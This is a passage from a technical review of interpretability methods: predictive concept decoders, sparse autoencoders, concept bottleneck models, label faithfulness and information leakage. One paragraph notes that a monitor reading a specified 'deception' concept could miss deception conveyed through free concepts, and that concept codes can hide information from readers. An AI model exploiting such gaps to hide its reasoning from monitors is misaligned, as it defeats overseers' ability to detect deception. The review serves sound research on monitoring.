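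PCDs differ from SAEs in three ways that could explain the plateau. They have a learned decoder, predict output instead of activations, and predict later tokens instead of current ones. To separate these factors, Huang and colleagues trained two SAEs with $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$, one scored on predictions at the current 16 tokens and one on predictions at the following 16. Both levelled off as the PCD did, and their coverage even fell as the data increased. The SAE scored on current tokens plateaued without a learned decoder or a future target, so a plateau requires neither. The most likely cause is therefore the output-based objective.

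Huang and colleagues guess that this kind of objective may be too easy and so give a sparser training signal than reconstruction. Reconstruction sets a target for all 4,096 entries of every activation, and using 50 or fewer active concepts always leaves some error to reduce. Predicting the next token may require only a few facts, and once the concepts supply these, representing anything else does little to lower the loss.

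The PCD's prediction loss fell steadily throughout training, which complicates this guess because the system was still learning. The later gains may have come from the decoder, or from changes in the encoder that made the concepts more useful without making them easier to label.

Harder versions of the objective would test whether easiness causes the plateau. The decoder could skip the first few suffix tokens, or training could use passages whose endings depend heavily on the hidden prefix. Another option is to add $\mathcal{L}_{\text{later}}$ to the output-trained SAEs, which would give them targets at many layers. If easiness is the cause, the plateau should come later in each case, at the same $k$ and with the same data. A further check would be to add a small reconstruction term to the PCD's loss and gradually raise its weight. If none of these changes moved the plateau, the cause would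 more likely be something else in the training recipe.

### Better for the reader, worse for the decoder

Huang and colleagues replaced the PCD's encoder with their best SAE, froze it, and trained only the decoder. This system did poorly on questions about users' gender and age. Once pretraining reached 36 million tokens, however, the ordinary PCD matched a decoder that reads the whole activation. The SAE version and the ordinary PCD both have a bottleneck, so the bottleneck alone can't explain the failure. Huang and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the decoder need to learn together.

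For the other result, Huang and colleagues added the direction for a known concept, such as oceans or denim, to the subject model's activations. They checked the labels of the 16 concepts in each dictionary that best matched the added direction. Both dictionaries reliably had at least one related label among the 16, but the SAE had more that were directly relevant. Huang and colleagues say that standard SAEs may still be the best dictionaries for studying activations.

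These results are compatible because a reader has only the labels, whereas the decoder has learned in training what combinations of concepts imply. In one example, the system prompt implies that the user is male, and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant PCD concepts have labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", which would puzzle a reader because neither name appears in the prompt. A decoder could learn that the two concepts tend to accompany male users and treat them as evidence of gender, which would be leakage because the labels mention only names.

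Redundancy can also help a reader but hurt the decoder's prediction. If an activation strongly represents oceans, an SAE can use several of its places for concepts labelled "sea", "ships" and "coast". Their agreement reassures the reader, but each near-duplicate gives the decoder little new information and takes a place that a different concept could have used. Joint training favours variety, because a concept improves the prediction only if it adds to what the others already supply.

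The injection test may also favour SAEs because it adds a strong direction for a single topic, which is the kind of pattern SAEs learn to capture when trained on reconstruction. A user's gender is probably a weaker part of the activation in a message about hormones, so an SAE can drop it with only a small increase in reconstruction error.

The frozen-SAE result could mean that the concepts were inadequate or, if both $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{emb}}$ came from the SAE, that the concepts were adequate but in a form the decoder could not easily use. Freezing the SAE's $W_{\text{enc}}$ and training a new $W_{\text{emb}}$ would distinguish these explanations. If accuracy recovered, a designer could keep the SAE's more readable labels with little loss of answer accuracy.

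### Do dictionaries find real units?

These comparisons all rely on scores that may be poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything real. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the concepts, while the fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of them. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the others 7–9%, and nearly all of those were the most common ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most rare concepts, which may include the ones that matter for unusual behaviour.

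They then used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to compare ordinary SAEs with partly random versions. One version fixed the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ at random values, and another fixed the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let training change each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The best random versions scored close to ordinary SAEs on auto-interp (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a named property from a single concept (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). TopK had no special advantage here, so its success on artificial data may not carry over to language models.

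Calling the soft-frozen version "random" overstates how constrained it was. A unit vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where training can choose any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $r$. It can therefore have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any target. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

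The auto-interp comparison has a similar weakness. The score depends on when a concept is active, which $W_{\text{enc}}$ controls, and the soft-frozen version trained $W_{\text{enc}}$ freely. The version with a random $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a stricter test, and only about 30% of its concepts scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. This is still a surprising number of readable labels for random directions.

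The differences are also more consistent than they appear from the averages. Over three seeds, trained SAEs significantly outperformed random versions at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at detecting properties in 21, and at editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the subject model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on language models with random weights scored about as well on auto-interp as SAEs trained on normal models. A model with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input text, so an SAE can find concepts that track particular words. According to a comment on the forum post *Can somebody ELI5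 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, other interpretability researchers accepted the result but attributed part of it to the auto-interp method. If they are right, the auto-interp score is a weak test, and the similar scores don't show that SAEs trained on normal models find nothing.

A small lead in auto-interp score is therefore weak evidence for one objective over another. Question answering may be more informative, since the frozen SAE and the jointly trained encoder differed clearly on it. A useful control would be a PCD trained with a random, frozen $W_{\text{enc}}$. If it answered nearly as well as a PCD with a trained encoder, the decoder would account for most of the performance.

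In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether there is one correct dictionary. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they inserted concepts from larger SAEs for GPT-2 small into smaller ones. Some concepts reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed that information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 concepts had a concept for the phrase "make sure", but a dictionary of 768 had nothing similar.

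Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that training for sparsity favours concepts that combine simpler ones. Suppose that inputs vary in colour and shape, with three options for each. Six concepts can describe them all, but every input then needs two active concepts. With a dictionary of nine combinations, such as "blue square", each input needs only one. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the concept directions of a 49,152-concept SAE. The second SAE split a concept for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Given only the descriptions of a concept's parts, a language model picked the right concept from five options 73% of the time. However, the splits are far from complete, since the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions.

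This is another reason for readers of a concept bottleneck to be careful about what is missing from the list. "Germany" may be absent because "Einstein" already covers it. But a dictionary's reports can be true even if the dictionary isn't canonical. For example, "blue square" and "blue, square" describe the same input. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

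*Position* (2025) offers a different defence, arguing for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. It observes that the negative results mostly come from tasks with known concepts, such as detecting whether a given concept is present, while the positive results come from finding concepts that nobody had specified. A PCD is used for both kinds of task. Asking what the model is thinking about means searching for unknown concepts, but checking whether "legal liability" is on the list means detecting a known one, and SAEs have a weaker record at that.

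### Concepts that people specify

None of the three objectives guarantees that the dictionary will contain a particular concept someone wants to monitor, such as deception. One response is to specify some concepts in advance and learn the rest during training. The most detailed tests of this approach use image models.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) started with an SAE of 65,536 concepts for the image encoder CLIP. The SAE covered 96% of a standard list of 1,197 visual concepts, but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. They scored each concept on how well it matched a name and on how reliably activating it steered a larger model's output towards that name. They kept the best 30,000 and added user-specified concepts that were missing. A second CLIP model supplied training targets for the added concepts, so nobody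 had to label images by hand.

| Concepts | Match to a name | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Kept from the SAE | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Specified by the user | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Final dictionary | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement in the final averages came from removing low-scoring concepts. The specified concepts matched their names best but steered less well than the ones kept from the SAE. Their naming score may also be inflated, because a CLIP model provided their targets and a larger CLIP model scored them.

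Both pruning scores compare each concept with names from a fixed list, so concepts that no name fits will tend to score poorly and be removed from the dictionary. Those may be the most valuable concepts for an auditor looking for something unexpected.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, took more care to separate the two kinds of concept. For each specified concept, other models labelled whether it was present in an image and where. The encoder learned to predict both labels from the vision model's activations, and the specified concepts then rebuilt as much of each activation as they could. Only after this did a set of free concepts learn to rebuild the remainder:

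$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{free}} = \lambda_1 \lVert \hat{h}_{\text{free}} + \hat{h}_{\text{concept}} - h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert z_{\text{free}} \rVert_1 .$$

Here $h$ is the activation, the two $\hat{h}$ terms are the parts rebuilt from each kind of concept, and $z_{\text{free}}$ holds the scores of the free concepts. Training in this order discourages the free concepts from duplicating the specified ones. The location labels helped the specified concepts capture what they were meant to. Concepts for facial features rebuilt the face better than the background, whereas those from a method trained only on presence labels rebuilt both about equally well. However, the method needs labels for every specified concept, and Ding and colleagues used only 36 free units to capture everything else.

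A specified list of concepts can also mislead when it omits an important one. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and tracks only the distances to the two poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but descending below the surface shortens both. The paper's method looks for such contradictions between specified and discovered concepts. In simulations, it detected the missing concept when it weighted directions by their effect on the output, much as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}$ does, but not when it used ordinary geometric similarity.

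Free concepts can fill such gaps, but Parisini and colleagues note that adding a path around the specified concepts makes a model more expressive but less interpretable. The same would apply to a PCD with a mixed dictionary. The "deception" concept could be inactive while several free concepts together conveyed to the decoder that the model was deceiving someone. A reader who monitored only the specified concepts would miss this, so the free concepts would still need their own labels and checks.

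## Do the concepts mean what their names say?

Training a PCD produces 32,768 directions without names, which another model labels afterwards. A person who checks an answer against the list of active concepts reads these labels, but the decoder receives only vectors. The check can therefore fail if a label is wrong about when its concept is active, or if the concept gives the decoder information that the label omits. In this section, "faithful" means true of what the subject model represents, not of what drives its behaviour.

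### How concepts get their labels

A language model writes each label from the passages where the concept scores highest. Researchers then test whether the label predicts where the concept is active in new passages.

Huang and colleagues did this for every concept in the dictionary they trained on 72 million tokens. Their test is simulation: a language model finetuned for the task reads only the label and a new passage, and predicts the concept's score at each token. The auto-interp score is the Pearson correlation between the actual scores $s_t$ and the predicted scores $\hat{s}_t$:

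$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(\hat{s}_t - \bar{\hat{s}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{s}_t - \bar{\hat{s}})^2}} .$$

For example, a concept labelled "handbags" might score 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1 on the words "her new handbag and shoes". If the simulator predicts 0, 1, 3, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.85. It is high because the simulator predicts the peak at "handbag", even though it misses the weaker response to "shoes".

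Simulation takes a lot of compute because it needs a number for every token. Detection takes less because a judge model receives the label and a passage and predicts only whether the label applies. Fuzzing also tests location by marking some words in the passage and having the judge predict whether the concept is active on those words.

*Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) used detection on image models, with up to 100 active and 100 inactive images per concept. The method was checked on directions trained to detect known facial attributes. The attributes' true names scored 88.2% and model-generated labels scored 85.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The true names scored below 100% because the directions didn't match the attributes perfectly, so even a correct label can lose points.

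Balanced tests like this one don't reflect how rare most concepts are. An average PCD concept is in the top 16 for one token in 2,048, so it is active in at most about one in 128 passages of 16 tokens. If a label fits 90% of the passages where its concept is active and 10% of the others, it would do well on a balanced test. In ordinary text, the concept would be active in only about 7% of the passages that fit the label, since $0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 \times 127) \approx 0.07$. But when the concept is active, the label probably fits the text.

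### Reading a label off the direction

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, label a concept without looking at any passages. They take the concept's direction from an SAE and add it to the activations of a Gemma 3 model while the model reads a fixed prompt asking for an explanation. At each position in a chosen part of the prompt, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\hat{v} ,$$

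where $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length 1, $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activations at those positions, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The layers above the injection point learn to write the label, while the layers below stay frozen so that the direction keeps its meaning.

The training labels came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of SAE concepts. A judge model first filtered out vague or poorly supported labels. For concepts held out of training, a judge compared the new labels with Neuronpedia's. The table shows how often the two agreed at layer 16 of the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters. The last column covers low-numbered concepts, which this SAE's training prioritises for reconstruction.

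| Training labels | Standard filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, low-numbered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The model can't do this without training, but 1,500 examples produce most of the improvement. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and at later layers. With 12,000 labels and the standard filter, it was 19.6% for the 1-billion-parameter model at layer 7 and 24.5% for the largest model at layer 53. Without further training, the trained verbaliser reached 64.4% agreement on a second, smaller dictionary for the same layer under the standard filter.

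Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't show a label is correct, because Neuronpedia's labels can be wrong too. Neuronpedia labels one concept "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbaliser labels it "forever". The verbaliser's label is probably better, because the concept's strongest activations are all on the word "forever". But the verbaliser learned from labels that other models had written from top passages, so it may have picked up the same biases. The filter also removed the concepts that are hardest to describe, and a real dictionary contains many of those.

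The result most relevant to PCDs comes from injecting two directions at once, each at half strength. Injecting "exhaustion and fatigue" with "deadlines and timeframes" produced "deadlines and exhaustion". A PCD's decoder also receives a weighted sum of vectors, the columns of $W_{\text{emb}}$. The existing labels are based on passages and don't describe these columns. One way to label a column would be to give it to the decoder by itself and ask what it means. If the answer differed from the existing label, the reader would know that the label was missing something.

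### Labels that mislead

Some of the published PCD labels are hard to use. For example, a reader could not check a claim about a male user's gender against the "Jeff" and "Luis" labels that Huang and colleagues listed for him. A reader could check the user's gender when the system prompt said that the user was a woman, because the relevant labels were about gender identity and words such as "her", "girl" and "she".

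There are at least two possible reasons for the "Jeff" label. The concept may respond to men in general, with passages about people called Jeff ranked highest, in which case the label is too narrow. Or the concept may represent the name, and a male user's activation may point only slightly in its direction. Reading passages where the concept is only moderately active could help show which is right. If those passages were about other men, the label would need rewriting.

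Other labels are too broad. One concept was among the most active in 48 of 50 harmful requests that the subject model refused. Huang and colleagues connect it with legal liability, but its label also covers full stops, legal or formal contexts, responsibility and future events. The published example of these requests, "Give me instructions to build a bomb.", ends with a full stop. A concept that mostly tracked punctuation could produce the same count. Running the encoder on 50 harmless requests that end with full stops would show how much of the result is due to punctuation.

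When Huang and colleagues added a direction for "dog" to the activations, one of the best-matching concepts had a label about the characters "(s" marking a plural. A reader who has only the label can't tell whether the concept was unrelated to "dog" or the label was wrong.

One cause of bad labels is looking only at the strongest activations. Meissen and colleagues tested this by varying how they chose the images shown to the labelling model.

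| Images shown for each concept | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, above the 10th percentile | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Random, above the 50th percentile | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Random, above the 90th percentile | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| The most extreme | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

The percentiles rank images by how active the concept is, counting only images where it is active. On the two real datasets, the images that activated a concept most strongly gave the worst labels. For example, a concept for pale tissue staining might respond most strongly to empty slides, which have no stain. The top images also resemble each other, so they don't show the labelling model what else the concept responds to. Strong activations helped on the synthetic faces, which contain no such outliers.

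Web text contains many outliers, such as boilerplate and long lists of names, so PCD labels probably have the same bias. The auto-interp score may not reveal it, because a label that fits only the extremes will score well if the new passages are also ones where the concept is very active. But in use, a concept only needs to be among the top 16 for its token, and its score can be far below its maximum.

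These errors don't affect the decoder's answers. Shuffling all 32,768 labels at random would leave every answer the same, so the PCD's accuracy is not evidence that the labels are right.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Even an accurate label can leave out something that the concept conveys. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. If the input contains any evidence of spread, training can lead the model to encode it in the value for tumour grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread as well.

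Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c) .$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $c$ contains the true values of the concepts, and $\hat{c}$ contains the values the model passes on. $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty in bits. Leakage is therefore how much the model's values reveal about the answer beyond what the true concepts reveal.

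For example, suppose a set of passages all concern contracts, and the user is a landlord in half of them and a tenant in the other half. The label "contracts" fits every passage, so it leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the user's role. If the encoder gives the concept a score of 2 for landlords and 3 for tenants, the reader sees "contracts" for both, but the score removes all the uncertainty and the leakage is 1 bit. If this pattern holds only 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the leakage is 0.53 bits.

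Combinations of concepts can leak information in the same way. Suppose that "contracts", "money" and "law" all fit every passage, but the encoder can list only two of them. If it lists "contracts" and "money" for landlords, and "contracts" and "law" for tenants, the choice again reveals the role completely. This can happen even if the scores are hidden and each concept is either on or off.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true concepts alone and one from the true concepts together with the model's values. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average log losses. On synthetic data with a known source of leakage, the estimates mostly fell as that source shrank. A few were negative, which is impossible for actual leakage, so small estimates need caution.

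This definition misses leakage between concepts when the concepts' true values together determine the answer. In a test by Parisini and colleagues, the model has to compute "concept 1 or concept 2", so Makonnen's measure is zero whatever the model does. Parisini and colleagues measure each concept separately. If each concept is true half the time, independently of the other, the true value of concept 1 gives 0.31 of the 0.81 bits needed to determine the answer. If the model's value for concept 1 copies the answer, it gives all 0.81. The extra 0.5 bits is leakage, which matters to anyone who reads the concepts one at a time.

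In their experiment, such copying depended on how much the training rewarded accurate concepts. Joint training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}}$ penalises wrong concept values and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ penalises wrong answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the values for concept 1 also depended somewhat on concept 2 and on the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, their distribution looked more like that of the answer than that of concept 1.

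Parisini and colleagues write that their "hard" models, which use binary concept values, cannot leak by definition. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with binary concepts still leaked, though less. The two claims are compatible because a hard model, as Parisini and colleagues use the term, also trains its two parts separately. Its predictor is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn a code. Without separate training, the problem in the landlord example above can still occur even if the values are binary.

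### Random concepts and the number of effective concepts

A bottleneck with enough concepts can work well even if the concepts mean nothing. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove this for image classifiers that compute concepts with one matrix and classes with another. Let $d$ be the number of dimensions in the image representation, and replace the concepts with $k$ random directions. For any linear score with weights $w$ that a classifier could compute from the full representation, the expected squared error of the best approximation from the $k$ random concepts is at most

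$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E(k) = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d ,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the representation along any direction. Once there are as many random concepts as dimensions, their values determine the representation completely, and the classifier can undo the randomness.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how easily this happens. If $W_c$ computes the concepts and $W_f$ the classes, the whole model computes $W_f W_c\,x$, a single matrix applied to the representation $x$. Such models scored over 85% on a set of 100 kinds of object with random strings of letters as "concepts", and also with terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear layer before the concepts so that the two matrices no longer combine into one.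 This removes one way to bypass the concepts, but a nonlinear encoder can still hide information in the concept values, as the tumour example shows.

Srivastava and colleagues instead limit how many concepts each class can use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of nonzero weights per class in $W_f$:

$$\mathrm{NEC} = \frac{\lVert W_f \rVert_0}{C} ,$$

where $\lVert W_f \rVert_0$ counts the nonzero weights and $C$ is the number of classes. The table compares random concepts with VLG-CBM, their own method, which uses an object detector to label which concepts are present in the training images. The averages are over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

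| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, NEC 5 | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| Random, average | 77.5% | 47.2% | 39.6% | 40.1% |
| VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |
| VLG-CBM, average | 88.6% | 66.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |

A strict limit lowers accuracy much more with random concepts than with real ones. Random concepts still do far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depends on the underlying network. With a different image network, five random concepts per class identified 68.9% of the birds, more than the 53.5% that an established method identified with meaningful concepts. That network probably already separated the species so well that almost any small set of directions was enough to tell them apart.

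Srivastava and colleagues also tested the common practice of training with many concepts but showing the user only the top five. When they kept only the five largest weights per class in three earlier models, between 49% and 98% of the bird predictions changed, so the top five concepts had not been enough to explain those predictions.

### A bottleneck made from a model's own concepts

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that even VLG-CBM leaks class information in a way that NEC does not detect. VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes in advance and looks for each concept only in images of those classes. When De Santis and colleagues replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network while using only one or two concepts per decision.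 If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of one species, every positive label identifies that species, whatever the phrase means. When they searched all images for every concept, accuracy fell sharply for both real and random phrases.

De Santis and colleagues' own method starts from a trained image classifier. They train an SAE on its activations and drop the concepts that are almost never active. GPT-4.1 then names each remaining concept from 10 images where it is active and 10 where it isn't. They treat the name only as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images, and train a new concept layer on those marks. The final model uses this layer instead of the SAE's scores, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the new layer's output.

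They also replace NEC with the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which they calculate for each decision. A concept's contribution $u_k$ to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. With the contributions sorted from largest to smallest, the count for one image and one class is

$$\min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s)} \ge 0.95 \sum_{k} u_k\Big\} ,$$

and NCC is the average over images and classes. A class can therefore draw on many concepts overall, as long as a few explain 95% of each decision.

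De Santis and colleagues give the accuracy at a limit of 5 and the average over the same six limits from 5 to 30, which is enough to calculate the average for the five looser limits.

| Dataset | Original classifier | NCC 5 | Average, NCC 5–30 | Implied average, NCC 10–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

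With five concepts per decision, the model comes within 3 to 7 points of the original classifier. On birds, the strongest competitor without the class leak scored 69.1% at the same limit. Allowing more concepts adds little, and some of that gain may be leakage. In the random-phrase test on birds, the real concepts did clearly better than random phrases at limits of 3 to 5, but only about as well at 10 or more. De Santis and colleagues state that NCC can't eliminate leakage, because models with random phrases remain far more accurate than chance.

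Retraining on the concept names makes accuracy depend on how good they are. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that wrote vaguer names and less accurate marks, accuracy on ImageNet at a limit of 5 dropped from 72.2% to 56.8%. In a PCD, by contrast, worse labels would not reduce accuracy, so nobody would notice them from the answers. Even GPT-4.1's marks agreed with human ones on only 69% of bird images when it saw 25 images at once, and 74% when it saw one at a time, although the human marks were themselves unreliable. GPT-4.1 also wrongly named a few skin-lesion concepts after skin tone, probably because the highlighting in the example images drew its attention to the surrounding skin.

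### Leakage in a Predictive Concept Decoder

In Parisini and colleagues' terms, a PCD's pretraining is joint training with $\lambda = 0$, because no descriptions exist yet for the concepts to match. The labelling model later describes whatever part of the encoder and decoder's shared code shows up in the top passages. PCDs clearly have two of the causes of leakage that Parisini and colleagues identify: the concept values are exact numbers, and the concepts have no supervision.

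The leak that Srivastava and colleagues describe is less of a concern for a PCD. With 16 fixed random concepts in 4,096 dimensions, their error bound is still 99.6% of its value with no concepts. TopK retains more than a fixed random set because it selects the directions that match best, but a PCD can't simply reconstruct the whole activation from 16 scores. If a PCD leaks, it's more likely because training determined what information those scores carry.

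Freezing the encoder before finetuning prevents it from developing new codes, because training on the questions can't change how it scores concepts. But the decoder keeps learning, and it can still answer questions using any regularity that pretraining left in the concepts, for example that "Jeff" tends to be active for male users.

Leakage would also help explain why the PCD with a frozen SAE encoder answered questions so poorly. An SAE trained only on reconstruction can't learn a code jointly with the PCD's decoder, so the PCD would lose any accuracy that came from such codes. Leakage is only one possible explanation, because poorly chosen concepts or an unfamiliar vector format would produce the same result.

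Leakage could be measured by having a judge model read each passage and mark which of a few hundred labels fit it. These marks would be the $c$ in Makonnen's formula. One classifier would predict the user's gender from the marks alone, and another from the marks and the encoder's scores. If the second did much better, the concepts would be conveying information about gender that their labels don't describe. Labels can also be wrong, so the result would combine labelling errors and leakage, but the two have the same effect for someone auditing an answer.

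### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer concepts, which leaves less room for a hidden code and gives the reader less to check. In the image models, real concepts also outperformed random ones most clearly when few concepts were allowed. But allowing fewer concepts discards more true information along with the hidden information, and the remaining concepts can still leak.

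Another option is to replace each of the 16 scores with a 1, so that the encoder could not use a score of 2 or 3 to distinguish landlords from tenants. It could still do so through its choice of concepts, which can carry nearly 200 bits per token. The decoder would also lose legitimate information, since it could no longer distinguish a passage mostly about contracts from one that mentions them once. It would need retraining on binary values because it was trained on weighted sums.

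A stronger remedy is to give the decoder the label text instead of vectors, so it reads what the person reads. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, built a related system for images using CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space. They approximate each image's vector as a weighted sum of the vectors for a few concept labels, discard the remainder, and classify the image from the sum. Over 11 datasets, this method averaged 87.0%, against 87.4% for a classifier that reads the full vector.

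That is a small loss, but the system still passes on exact weights as well as concept names. In zero-shot tests, the approximated vectors classified images as accurately as the originals (69.7% for both). The weighted sums evidently preserve nearly all the information these tasks need, but some of it may be in the weights rather than the names. A PCD that passed on only the names would be a stricter test.

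Replacing the soft tokens with written labels would also take more compute. PCD labels are often around 20 words long, so the 256 entries for a 16-token passage would take up roughly 5,000 words instead of 16 soft tokens. The error signal can't easily flow back through written text, so the encoder would no longer learn together with the decoder, and the frozen-SAE result suggests that this could hurt accuracy badly. Labelling errors would also lead directly to wrong answers, but they would then show up as lower accuracy, which they don't now.

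Even then, a decoder trained on label text could learn that the word "Jeff" tends to go with male users, and the encoder's choice of labels could still be a private code in text. Using a language model that hasn't been trained on label text would prevent this, for the same reason that separate training protects a hard concept bottleneck model. A simpler check, borrowed from the random-phrase test, is to shuffle the labels among the concepts, retrain the decoder on the shuffled text, and compare its accuracy with the original's. If accuracy barely changed, the decoder would be treating the labels as arbitrary symbols.

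Finally, a designer could follow De Santis and colleagues and retrain the encoder to match its labels. Naming each concept and marking the images cost them about $0.16. At that price, 32,768 concepts would cost a little over $5,000, which is affordable. The bigger drawback is that the encoder would lose anything the labelling model failed to put into words, including any concept an auditor doesn't yet have a name for.

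## How much information can a short list of concepts carry?

A list of 16 concepts is much smaller than the activation it came from, but it can carry more information than its length suggests. Its capacity limits how much information about the activation can reach the decoder, including information that the labels don't describe.

### Counting the lists

A message that can take $N$ different values carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. An encoder that chooses $k$ of $m$ concepts has $\binom{m}{k}$ possible lists, so when $k$ is much smaller than $m$, the choice carries at most about

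$$\log_2 \binom{m}{k} \approx k \log_2 m - \log_2 k!$$

bits. A PCD's dictionary has 32,768 concepts, or $2^{15}$, so naming one concept takes 15 bits and naming 16 in order takes 240. The order doesn't matter, which saves $\log_2 16! \approx 44$ bits and leaves 196. An activation with 4,096 entries at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits.

Huang and colleagues' encoder also passes on each concept's score. At 8 bits per score, this adds 128 bits to a list of 16 concepts.

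| Active concepts | Bits in the choice | Bits with 8-bit scores | Share of the activation's bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 196 | 324 | 0.5% |
| 32 | 362 | 618 | 0.9% |
| 50 | 536 | 936 | 1.4% |
| 64 | 664 | 1,176 | 1.8% |

The number of active concepts doesn't limit information by itself. At 16 bits per score, the scores of 16 concepts could carry more information than the choice of concepts does, and a single score with unlimited precision could in theory carry any amount of information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of simplicity, parsimony (how few entities an explanation contains) and conciseness (how few bits it takes), and TopK enforces only parsimony.

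The decoder receives a weighted sum of 16 columns of $W_{\text{emb}}$, but summing doesn't reduce the capacity much in principle. With 4,096 dimensions and almost any choice of columns, two different lists give different sums. In practice, rounding and the decoder's ability to tell the sums apart limit the capacity.

For comparison, a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so a written explanation of 500 tokens carries at most about 8,500 bits. The concept lists for 26 tokens can carry the same amount if they include 8-bit scores.

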